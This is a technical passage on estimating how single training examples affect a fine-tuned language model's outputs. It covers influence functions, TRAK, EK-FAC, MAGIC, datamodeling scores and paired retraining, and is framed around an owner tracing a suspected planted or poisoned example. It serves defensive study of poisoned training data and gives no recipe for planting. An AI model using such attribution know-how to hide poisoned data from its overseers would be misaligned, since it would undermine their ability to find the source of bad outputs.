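$$0.1\,w = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}},$$

and no ordinary algebra isolates w. Without the ridge there is no best weight at all, because the loss keeps falling as w grows.

Newton's method solves such problems numerically. It approximates the loss near the current weight with a parabola, moves to the parabola's minimum and repeats. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives 1.43 and the second gives 1.63, which is correct to two decimal places. With squared error, the first step would have reached the exact minimum. For a large model, each step requires solving a new linear system in which each example is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p).

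### How TRAK treats classification

TRAK handles cross-entropy by changing the output that it linearises. In place of a class score, Park and colleagues use

$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\log p=\log\big(1+e^{-f}\big),$$

where p is the probability of the correct class. The right-hand side is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, so a problem with thousands of classes becomes a single two-class problem in which every label is "correct". TRAK then takes one Newton step from the trained weights.

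The final estimator omits both the leverage correction and the factors p(1 − p) in the matrix, which can badly distort the size of an estimate. In the one-weight model, training ends at w = 1.63 with p = 0.84. Removing the only example returns the weight to 0, so the example's true effect is 1.63. The full Newton formula with the ridge gives exactly 1.63, but the shortened formula gives 1 − p = 0.16, a tenth of the true effect. TRAK's main test uses rank correlation, which doesn't penalise estimates that are all too small by the same factor. An owner can therefore use the scores to rank suspect examples, but not to predict the size of the shift from removing one.

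For a language model, Park and colleagues add up f over the predicted tokens. The link to logistic regression is then no longer exact, because the same sum can correspond to different losses. For example, two tokens that both have f = 0 have a total loss of 1.39, while two tokens with f = 2 and f = −2 have a total loss of 2.25, although f adds up to zero in both cases.

Averaging over several trained models multiplies the computation TRAK needs. As its last step, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. A suspected example with a small effect could therefore score zero only because of this step, which an owner interested in a single example can skip.

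### Kronecker-factored curvature

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the gradients at full length and simplifies the matrix to be inverted. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. But each token's gradient in this layer comes from just two shorter vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient b at its output. If a and b were statistically independent, the average over the data would split into two factors:

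$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes bb^{\top}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[bb^{\top}\big].$$

The Kronecker product ⊗ of two matrices multiplies each entry of the first by the whole of the second. The inverse of the resulting matrix is the Kronecker product of the two matrices' inverses, which together have only 138 million entries.

The two factors give a good set of directions in weight space, but their estimate of the curvature along those directions can be inaccurate. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions and measures the average squared gradient along each one. The ridge adds λ to every measured value. For this layer, the stored matrices take up about four times as much memory as the weights, but the same fit can be reused for every query.

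The method ignores curvature that links different layers and can miss correlations between tokens of the same text. Many implementations also leave out attention and cover only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still does this. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving out attention on a tiny language model with 1.2 million MLP weights and 0.4 million attention weights. The scoring time fell from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, and the accuracy score fell from 0.61 to 0.52.

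The two factors are averages over the whole dataset, so a single unusual example barely affects them. An unusual suspect's leverage h, when calculated from these factors, can therefore exceed 1, which is impossible with the exact matrix. Dividing by 1 − h would then reverse the sign of the estimate.

### Using only LoRA weights

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the network and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. Applying it to four such matrices in each of 32 layers gives 16.8 million trained weights in total. The gradients of 10,000 examples take up 336 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk without random projection.

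Ignoring the frozen weights doesn't make the estimate less accurate if the owner fine-tuned the model with LoRA, because training didn't change them. If the owner fine-tuned all the weights, the estimate describes a different training run, one that updated only LoRA's small matrices.

Linearisation also loses part of what the model learns in fine-tuning. One of the two thin matrices normally starts at zero, and while it is zero, changing the other has no effect on the output. A model linearised at the start of fine-tuning therefore ignores all learning in that other matrix. It leaves out the product of the two matrices' changes, as in the two-weight network abx. The kernel account of fine-tuning by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues concerns methods of this kind.

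### One training step, token by token

The change caused by a single training step is easier to calculate than that caused by a whole run, and it does not require squared error. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split it into three factors. Let π(·|x) be the list of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token after x, and let e be a list with 1 for the suspect's target token y′ and 0 elsewhere. With learning rate η, one step on the suspect example changes the log-probabilities on a query by approximately

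$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot|x)\approx\eta\,\big(I-\mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot|x)^{\top}\big)\,K(x,x')\,\big(e-\pi(\cdot|x')\big).$$

The last factor is the residual, which the kernel K maps to a change in the query's token scores. The first factor subtracts the average score change, weighted by the query's token probabilities, because only differences between scores affect those probabilities. The error is of order η².

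Suppose the only possible tokens are "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo". On the suspect prompt the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the planted target is "Oslo". The residual is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). If ηK is 0.1 times the identity matrix, the scores on the query change by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09. If the model's probabilities on the query are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average change weighted by those probabilities is −0.039. Subtracting it gives log-probability changes of −0.031, +0.019 and +0.129. "Rome" becomes more likely even though its score fell, because the score of "Paris" fell further.

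For whole texts, every token of the suspect's target affects every token of the measured reply. A 50-token target and a 200-token reply make 10,000 pairs, each with its own kernel table. Fortunately, the owner needs only the total:

$$\Delta\log p(y|x)\approx\eta\;\nabla\log p(y|x)\cdot\nabla\log p(y'|x').$$

Two backward passes give both gradients, already summed over tokens. The calculation is this simple because both texts are fixed in advance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains that in supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the given earlier tokens, not from tokens it has generated itself.

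*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, reduces complexity by applying the formula only to the first token of a reply. That token may largely determine whether a model refuses, but the shortcut would miss a brand name planted in the reply's third sentence.

The total can also hide large effects that cancel, with some tokens of the suspect text raising the reply's probability and others lowering it. Splitting the suspect text's gradient by token shows which passage matters. Coalson and colleagues do this because a long document may contain only a short harmful passage. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that each token's share also reflects the surrounding text, and that the sign of that share is hard to interpret.

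### Does relative influence stay stable?

To go from one step to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that an example's relative influence on different queries stays roughly stable, so the queries it affects most early on are still the ones it affects most later. This is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel.

They checked this directly on a small image network by calculating the kernel between 200 handwritten digits throughout 1,000 passes over the data. The size of the kernel still changed a lot after the first 30 passes, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most stayed fairly stable.

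For language models, the direct calculation required too much computation. The researchers instead divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors to get a lower bound on the size of the kernel. This bound was relatively stable during fine-tuning for several types of reply. This is weaker evidence than a direct calculation, because the kernel can change while its lower bound does not, and because averages over types of reply provide little information about one suspect training example and one query. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) nevertheless extends the assumption, calling it a reasonable hypothesis that relative influence after pretraining resembles relative influence during pretraining.

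The retraining formula also requires more than a stable ranking. If every kernel value doubled, the ratio s(x, x′)/s(x′, x′) would stay the same, and so would the prediction without a ridge. But if individual values change by different factors, the ratio can change even when the ranking doesn't.

A one-step estimate made at the start of training could have the wrong sign for the finished model. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, and the log-probability of rephrased versions of the training replies rose slightly at first and then fell. They explain that learning a reply initially raises the probability of similar replies too, but this effect weakens as the residual shrinks, and the trained reply then takes probability from the rest.

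By contrast, replies to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even on questions they did not answer. The researchers suggest that this explains some hallucinations. A planted reply could become more likely on unrelated prompts in the same way.

### How a small change alters a generated answer

A model's generated answer can change completely even when the log-probability of a fixed reply barely changes. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next token, and at some point gives "yes" a probability of 0.505 and "no" 0.495. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.02. If a suspect example shifts this difference by 0.03 in favour of "no", the model picks "no" and may go on to give an entirely different argument. The log-probability of "yes" falls by only about 0.015.

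When a model samples its tokens at random, a small shift in probability is unlikely to change any one token, but a long answer gives it many chances to do so. Suppose the suspect example moves half a percentage point of probability between tokens at every step. Even if the random draws for the two models match as closely as possible, the chance that their answers differ somewhere within 200 tokens is about 63%. Many of these differences would be harmless changes of wording.

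The owner can look for sensitive points by running the deployed model on the query and recording the difference in log-probability between the two most likely tokens at each step. Where this difference is small, it is a more useful measurement than the log-probability of the whole reply.

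## How closely do such estimates match real retraining?

The most direct test of an estimate is to retrain the model without the suspect example and compare the outputs. Most published tests instead remove many random examples at once, because this changes the outputs more and so needs fewer training runs. A method can do very well on such a test and still be wrong about a single example.

### The linear datamodeling score

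The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. For each query, Ilyas and Engstrom compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each of those outputs with the attribution method, which usually adds up its estimates for the examples left out.
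4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

They then average the correlations over all queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The score depends only on the order, so errors of scale don't affect it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that estimates from Kronecker-factored methods such as EK-FAC often correlate well with retraining but get the size of the change wrong by a large factor. They propose a correction that needs no retraining. Multiplying a training gradient by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse should give back the same gradient. If the result is five times too long, dividing the estimates by five corrects their scale.

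### Why a good score is weak evidence about one example

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the score with a few approximations. For one query, the score is then close to the correlation between estimated and exact influence across all training examples. In a large dataset, a single example hardly affects this correlation.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples whose influences average zero and have a typical size of 1. The suspect example's true influence is 20, but the method estimates it as 0 and gets every other example exactly right. The correlation between estimated and true influences is still 0.996. If the method instead estimates −20, which has the wrong sign, the correlation is 0.984.

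The test also provides little evidence about the suspect example, because few of the retrained models leave it out. Chen and colleagues trained 300 models for each share of data removed. With 1% removed, any given example would be missing from only about three of those models, each time along with 499 others.

Removing 500 examples also has a much larger effect than removing one. If the examples' effects are independent, the total effect varies between subsets by about 22 times the typical effect of a single example. If we treat the score as an ordinary correlation, a score of 0.96 leaves a prediction error of about 28% of that variation, or six times the typical effect of one example. Some of this error comes from removing so much data at once and would shrink for a single removal, but we can't tell how much from the score.

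### Run-to-run noise

The gaps that Bae and colleagues measured are one reason influence estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspected another reason, that noise hides the effect of removing a single example. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, then removed single training examples and retrained. They also estimated the effects with unrolled differentiation.

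The correlation between the predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was close to zero. The outputs varied so much between random seeds that the distributions with and without a given training example almost coincided. Averaging the outputs over many seeds revealed small differences between the means, which the method had predicted. The correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on matching their random choices.

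A simple calculation shows why so many seeds are necessary. Let τ be the typical size of the true effects, σ the run-to-run noise and m the number of runs averaged for each removed example. Even a perfect method can then expect a correlation of only

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}}.$$

If the noise is ten times as large as the effects, this correlation is 0.10 with one run, 0.71 with 100 runs and 0.90 with about 430. For random 1% subsets of 50,000 examples, where the effects are 22 times larger, the same method would score 0.91 with one run per subset. A low leave-one-out correlation therefore doesn't prove that a method is bad, but a single retraining with a new seed provides almost no evidence for or against an estimate.

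The team also checked whether the removals that change the mean output are the same ones that change its variance. They removed 20 random subsets from each of two datasets and trained 50 models per subset. The subsets that most changed the mean were rarely those that most changed the variance, with an overlap of 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance reasonably well. The ordinary score concerns the mean, so an owner worried about a poison that works in only a few runs can't rely on a good one.

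### MAGIC follows the training run itself

The highest scores come from MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom. It is also based on a first-order approximation, but not of the network. Give every training example a weight wᵢ in the loss, where 1 means ordinary training and 0 means removal. Let f(w) be the output on the query after a complete training run with those weights. MAGIC uses

$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1).$$

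MAGIC's derivatives account for every step of the actual training run, including the changing gradients, the optimiser and the order of the data, so the estimate can still be accurate when the network moves far from its starting weights. The method does assume that the outcome of training changes roughly linearly with the weights given to training examples. Linearised retraining makes a different assumption, that the network stays in the linear regime, and MAGIC's success isn't evidence for it.

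MAGIC computes the derivatives by going backwards through training from the last step. This requires the model's state at every step, but storing every state would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For 4,096 steps, it can keep about 48 states while running the equivalent of four training runs in total, plus the backward calculations.

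Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all random choices, so their test covers same-run removal and has no run-to-run noise. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA on about 270,000 instructions and replies. MAGIC also closely predicted the size of the changes in loss, which a high score does not require.

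TRAK and EK-FAC did far worse. The better of them scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and on Gemma-2B neither did better than random guessing. Their predictions also had the wrong order of magnitude. Part of the gap may arise because these methods are designed to predict an average over training runs, while the test measures one specific run with fixed seeds. But the fixed seeds are unlikely to explain a score near zero, so the result is a serious reason for caution about using these lower-compute methods on a fine-tuned language model.

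MAGIC's scores fell as more data was removed, up to 20%, the largest share tested. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, which makes the linear estimate diverge from the actual outcome of training as the dataset shrinks.

### Where the straight line could miss a poison

Accuracy for small random subsets does not guarantee accuracy for a single memorised example. If a suspect's gradient in a linearised model is perpendicular to every other training gradient, training with weight w on the suspect closes a fraction 1 − e^(−wτ) of the gap to the planted target, where τ now stands for ηt k(x′, x′). Removing the suspect changes w from 1 to 0, which reduces this fraction by 1 − e^(−τ). MAGIC would estimate the reduction as τe^(−τ), the slope at w = 1 multiplied by the full change of 1 in w.

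If τ is 0.1, the suspect closes 9.5% of the gap and MAGIC predicts 9.0%. If τ is 3, the suspect closes 95% of the gap, but MAGIC predicts only 15%. Ordinary influence functions have the same weakness with high-leverage examples, and computing the derivative exactly doesn't remove it.

The random subsets in the tests probably contain few examples of this kind, and any they do contain have little effect on the score. A planted example could easily be of this kind if it contradicts the rest of the data and the model is trained on it several times.

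### Smooth training and its cost

MAGIC also fails if tiny changes in the data weights cause erratic changes in the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often behaves this way, and that the derivatives can even be infinite. They test for this by training once on the original data, once with a small random change to it, and once with twice that change. If training is smooth, most of the model's parameters keep moving in the same direction from one run to the next.

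For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom made training smoother by widening the network, normalising values before the activation functions rather than after, and scaling down the final outputs. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. For Gemma-2B, they added a small constant to the Adam optimiser's formula to stop the derivatives from growing too large.

Making training smoother helps an owner who has yet to train a model. If the deployed model came from an ordinary, non-smooth run, retraining it more smoothly produces a different model, and the derivatives apply to that new model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest the simpler remedy of training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The estimate then leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

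One MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, because each query needs its own backward pass through training. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows.

With this much compute, MAGIC estimates the influence of every training example on one query, which suits a model owner who has seen a bad answer and is looking for its source. An owner who already suspects a particular example would do better to remove it and retrain. That takes a single training run and gives the actual effect on every query instead of an estimate.

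### Cheaper approximations

Ilyas and Engstrom explain that SOURCE, a 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, starts from the same recursive formula as MAGIC but approximates the influence function instead of computing it exactly.

Chen and colleagues keep the exact calculation but share it between queries. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass can measure the influence of all training examples on any weighted sum of queries. An owner who only wants the average effect on 100 prompts can therefore get it with the same amount of computation as one query.

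Chen and colleagues measure a limited number of such sums and use them to estimate the influences on each query. They pair each backward pass with a forward pass, which determines how much of each measurement belongs to each query. They choose the sums to minimise the total error over all queries in one method, MAGE, and to achieve a high datamodeling score in the other, SPELL. The table gives scores for 500 queries.

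| Model | Method | Backward passes | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| | SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short stories | MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| | SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPELL did better than the other methods compared that were practical to run, but its scores are much too low to rely on it for estimating one example's effect on one query. A low total error can be misleading. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's total error was only 16% of the size of the true influences, yet its datamodeling score was 0.34. The total error mostly reflects the queries with the largest influences, while the score gives every query equal weight.

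MAGIC's result for the language model is more encouraging. The fine-tuning set had 2,048 examples, so removing 1% meant removing about 20, which is much closer to a single removal than 500. Removing 5% did not lower the score. At least for this small model, the outcome of fine-tuning was close to linear in the data weights. However, the examples were ordinary stories, and none had been planted to contradict the others.

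### Kernel regression in place of fine-tuning

These scores do not test the tangent kernel formula. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer with FreeShap, which replaces fine-tuning a language model with kernel regression. FreeShap calculates the empirical tangent kernel once, at the pretrained weights. To predict the result of fine-tuning on a subset of the data, it takes the matching rows and columns of the kernel matrix and solves for the outputs. Unlike the retraining formula, FreeShap's formula does not include the pretrained model's own outputs.

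Linearised retraining has been used to estimate Shapley values. An example's Shapley value is the average gain in test accuracy from adding it to a random subset of the other data, with every subset size weighted equally. With real fine-tuning, each subset would require training a new model.

To compare the estimates with real fine-tuning, the team used BERT and 500 training examples from each of four classification tasks. They checked the values of 50 examples per task and repeated the experiment three times.

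| Task | Correlation, kernel regression | Correlation, one pass of real training per subset |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Film review sentiment (MR) | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Recognising whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The kernel therefore captures much of what fine-tuning does, and more than a shortened training run does. But with a correlation of 0.57 to 0.84, errors on individual examples can still be large. A Shapley value also averages over small subsets, where one example matters far more than in the full dataset, so good agreement on that average does not show that the kernel predicts the effect of removing an example from the full dataset. The team also applied FreeShap to Llama 2, but they compared it with real fine-tuning only on BERT and left text generation for future work.

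Another of their experiments tested leave-one-out effects directly. They placed each of 50 examples in five different samples of training data and checked whether removing it always changed test accuracy in the same direction. In 11 of 12 combinations of task and dataset size, the direction was inconsistent for 78% to 100% of examples. Choosing each direction by coin toss would make 94% of examples inconsistent. Shapley values were steadier, with 18% to 66% of examples inconsistent.

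Test accuracy is coarse because it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so log-probabilities might give steadier results. Even then, an effect measured in one dataset may not carry over to a resampled version.

### Training on one example as a direct measurement

The effect of adding an example is easy to measure. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned a model on one example, recorded how the loss changed on others, then went back to the original model and repeated this with the next example. This avoids the noise that a second full training run would add to the comparison.

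A simple check of the kernel approximation is whether influence is symmetric. By the one-step formula, a small step of plain gradient descent on example A should change the loss on B exactly as much as a step on B changes the loss on A. When Matelsky and colleagues trained a small image network on pictures of clothing and then fine-tuned it on single handwritten digits, the influences were roughly symmetric.

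They repeated the experiment with Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, using facts about made-up things. This time the influences were generally asymmetric, so the simple kernel picture did not hold. Either curvature or the optimiser could be the cause. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which breaks the symmetry even in a perfectly linear model. An owner who runs this check should therefore use plain gradient descent and a small step.

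Training on one example can also expose mistakes in the gradient code, because the measured change should match the predicted one when the step is small enough. But this tests the effect of adding an example, so it cannot confirm an estimate of the effect of removing one.

### Checking one estimate by paired retraining

Removal requires a comparison between two training runs that differ only in the suspect. For a model fine-tuned on a modest dataset, this is often affordable:

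1. Repeat the original fine-tuning with the same checkpoint, random seeds, data order, software and hardware. If the result does not reproduce the deployed model's outputs, the difference shows how much noise remains.
2. Run it again with the suspect's loss multiplied by zero. The suspect should keep its place in the data order, so that all other examples stay in the same batches. If the code averages the loss over a batch, it should still divide by the original batch size.
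3. Subtract the second model's output on each query from the first's. This is the retraining effect for same-run removal.
4. Do the same for a few ordinary examples chosen at random.

The last step matters because training can amplify a tiny change until the two runs produce quite different models. If removing any example shifts the query by 0.2, a shift of 0.2 from removing the suspect is unremarkable. It is a real effect in that run, but it has little to do with what the suspect contains.

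To learn the average effect, the owner must repeat the comparison with different seeds. Suppose first that the runs are not paired, so the models with and without the suspect use independent seeds. Let σ be the run-to-run noise, measured as a standard deviation, and δ the effect to detect. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of runs in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

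With noise of 0.3 and an effect of 0.1, this gives about 141 runs with the suspect and 141 without. Halving the effect to 0.05 raises each number to about 565. The owner can reuse the runs on the full training set to test other suspects, but each new suspect needs its own set of runs that leave it out.

Pairing can reduce these numbers a great deal. If both runs in a pair share a seed and data order, and their outputs have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of pairs is

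$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

With ρ = 0.9, about 14 pairs (28 training runs instead of 282) are enough for an effect of 0.1, or a few more because the noise is estimated from so small a sample. With ρ = 0, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs. The correlation depends on how much the two runs in a pair diverge, which the owner can measure from the first few pairs before deciding how many more to train.

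The same runs can test the estimation method as well as the suspect. The owner can choose a dozen examples with a wide range of predicted effects, including some with large residuals, and remove each in turn. Plotting the measured effects against the predictions shows whether the method gets both the order and the size of the effects right. If the measured effects are consistently three times the predicted ones, the estimate for the suspect is probably too small as well. If the points show no clear slope, either the method fails on this model or the measurements need more seeds.

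## When does a large fine-tuning update break the linear approximation?

Paired retraining can reveal that an estimate is wrong, but it takes several training runs. Some warning signs need far less computation, because the linearised model usually fails when the weights have moved too far from the reference weights. Two distances matter: how far fine-tuning moved the weights from the pretrained checkpoint (the run distance), and how far apart the final weights are with and without the suspect example (the example distance). The run distance can be large even if the suspect example contributed almost nothing to it.

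### How the error grows with distance

When the weights move from one point to another, the output on a query changes by the average gradient along the straight line between the points, multiplied by the weight change. The linearised model uses the gradient at the reference weights θ₀ instead of this average. Suppose the query's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. A fraction s of the way along the line, the gradient is then off by at most βs‖θ − θ₀‖. Adding up these errors gives

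$$\big|f(x;\theta)-f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)\big|\;\le\;\int_0^1 \beta s\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\,ds\;=\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

If the owner adds a suspect to a deployed model and expands around the deployed weights, only the example distance enters this bound. Removal is harder. With the pretrained checkpoint as the reference, the models with and without the suspect both lie at the far end of a fine-tuning run. Write d for the example distance, and R₊ and R₋ for the distances from the checkpoint to the models with and without the suspect. The errors in the two estimated effects are then at most

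$$\text{addition: } \frac{\beta}{2}\,d^2,\qquad\qquad \text{removal: } \beta\,d\;\frac{R_{+}+R_{-}}{2}.$$

With β = 1, a run distance of 1 and an example distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.005 for adding the example and about 0.1 for removing it.

Addition and removal differ more when the suspect is weak. The effect shrinks roughly in proportion to d. The error bound for addition shrinks with the square of d, so the percentage error falls as the suspect gets weaker. The bound for removal shrinks only in proportion to d, so the percentage error can stay the same however weak the suspect is. A small predicted displacement is therefore reassuring for addition, but for removal the run distance has to be small too.

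These bounds assume that the linearised model predicts the right weights, but it may not, because the gradients it uses may have changed during training. If the predicted weight change is wrong by a distance e, the estimate can be wrong by a further e times the length of the query's gradient. This can happen even if the query's output is perfectly linear in the weights.

### The worked example with a curved feature

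In the three-weight model, the predicted shifts on the query (1, 0, 0.5) were 1 for suspect A and 5 for suspect B. Suppose the suspect's third feature multiplies w + 0.05w² instead of w, where w is the third weight, while the query stays linear in w. In the clean model w is 0, where the extra term has no slope, so every gradient and both linear predictions stay the same.

Fitting suspect A now requires w + 0.05w² = 2, which gives w = 1.83 and a shift of 0.92 on the query. Fitting suspect B requires w + 0.05w² = 10, which gives w = 7.32 and a shift of 3.66. The prediction is 9% too large for A and 37% too large for B.

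| Case | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect A, full retraining | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Suspect B, full retraining | 5.00 | 3.66 |
| Suspect A, ridge of 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Suspect B, ridge of 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

With a ridge penalty, w rises only to 1.87 for suspect B, and the prediction is now slightly too small but within 5% of the truth. The feature gets steeper as w grows, so the penalised model can fit more of the planted target than the linearised model predicts.

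### Kernel drift

The tangent kernel changes as the gradients change. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the kernel matrix changes by at most 2Lβ times the distance the weights have moved, where L is the fastest rate at which the training outputs change with the weights, and β now applies to those outputs. If L is 1, β is 0.1 and the run distance is 1, the kernel could change by up to 0.2. That might be minor for the ordinary kernel, but it is five times the size of a conditional kernel of 0.04, like suspect B's.

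There is an exact formula for the effect of a changing kernel. With squared error and very small gradient steps, the output on a query after training for a time T is

$$f(x;\theta_T)=f(x;\theta_0)+\eta\sum_j\int_0^T k_t(x,x_j)\,r_j(t)\,dt ,$$

where k_t is the kernel at the weights reached by time t and r_j(t) is the residual of training example j. In effect, the formula uses a kernel averaged along the training path, which gives more weight to times when the residual was large. Linearised retraining replaces k_t with the kernel at the start. The exact formula can't replace retraining, because the owner only knows the path of the run that took place, and removal also requires the path of the run without the suspect.

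In the curved example, if the model keeps fitting the clean examples, each small rise in the output on the suspect shifts the output on the query by that rise times the current value of s(x, x′)/s(x′, x′). For suspect B, this ratio starts at 2.5 and falls to 1.44 as w grows. Its average, 1.83, times the residual of 2 gives the true shift of 3.66. The linear prediction uses the starting value of 2.5 throughout.

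### Which language tasks stay close to linear?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the linear approximation on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label, and drew five random training sets for each setting. For each task, they compared fine-tuning with a classifier built from the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. They also checked whether the linearised model followed the fine-tuned one and whether the kernel stayed similar during training.

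The kernel classifier came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of these also passed the other two checks consistently. The table shows some of the results for plain gradient descent with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Product review sentiment (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Opinion polarity of short phrases (MPQA) | 84.8 | 81.2 |
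| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Prompts brought the kernel's performance much closer to that of fine-tuning. A prompt turns classification into filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing the words "great" and "terrible". On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one. Malladi and colleagues explain that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model starts with small errors and needs to change only a little. They prove that fine-tuning becomes linear as the model's width grows if these initial errors also shrink to zero.

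This explanation fits the tasks that consistently failed to show kernel behaviour, which were TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which doesn't describe the task. In MNLI and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, the label word "Maybe" produced ungrammatical text. The MPQA prompt suited full sentences, but many MPQA examples were only one or two words long.

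A planted example that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining starts with a large error, so it may be another case where the linear approximation fails. Malladi and colleagues did not test planted examples, and their thresholds were lenient for this purpose. A task passed the linearity check if the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. It passed the kernel check if the kernel's entries changed, on average, by no more than twice their original size. The team chose both thresholds by hand, and they are reasonable for deciding whether a kernel roughly describes fine-tuning, but an estimate of one example's effect could be badly wrong on a task that passes.

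### A different kernel for Adam

The ordinary tangent kernel assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with Adam or a variant of it. Early in training, Adam roughly follows the sign of each weight's gradient and ignores its size. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel for training on one example at a time:

$$k_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=g(x)\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(g(x')\big).$$

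This kernel is not symmetric, unlike the ordinary one. The suspect's effect on the query also depends on the sign of the suspect's residual but not its size. A slightly wrong planted target therefore moves the weights as far in one such step as a wildly wrong one, although the larger residual takes more steps to remove.

The optimizer takes the sign of the batch's summed gradient, so the examples' effects on the step are not additive. Suppose the clean examples contribute −0.3 to the gradient for one weight and the suspect example contributes +0.1. The sum is negative with or without the suspect example, so removing it does not change that weight's step. If the clean examples contribute only −0.05, the sum is +0.05, and removing the suspect example reverses the step.

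On most tasks the sign-based kernels did about as well as the ordinary one, but they describe only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite a contemporary proof that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, including late in training. For a long run with Adam, the squared-error formula therefore approximates the optimiser as well as the network.

### Holding the weights near the checkpoint

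One way to keep fine-tuning close to linear is to penalise movement away from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove two bounds for training with such a pull of strength λ. Let r₀ be the size of the initial residuals over the whole training set. After training for a time t,

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2Lr_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

$$\text{output gap}\le 2L^2r_0\Big(\frac{4\beta r_0}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

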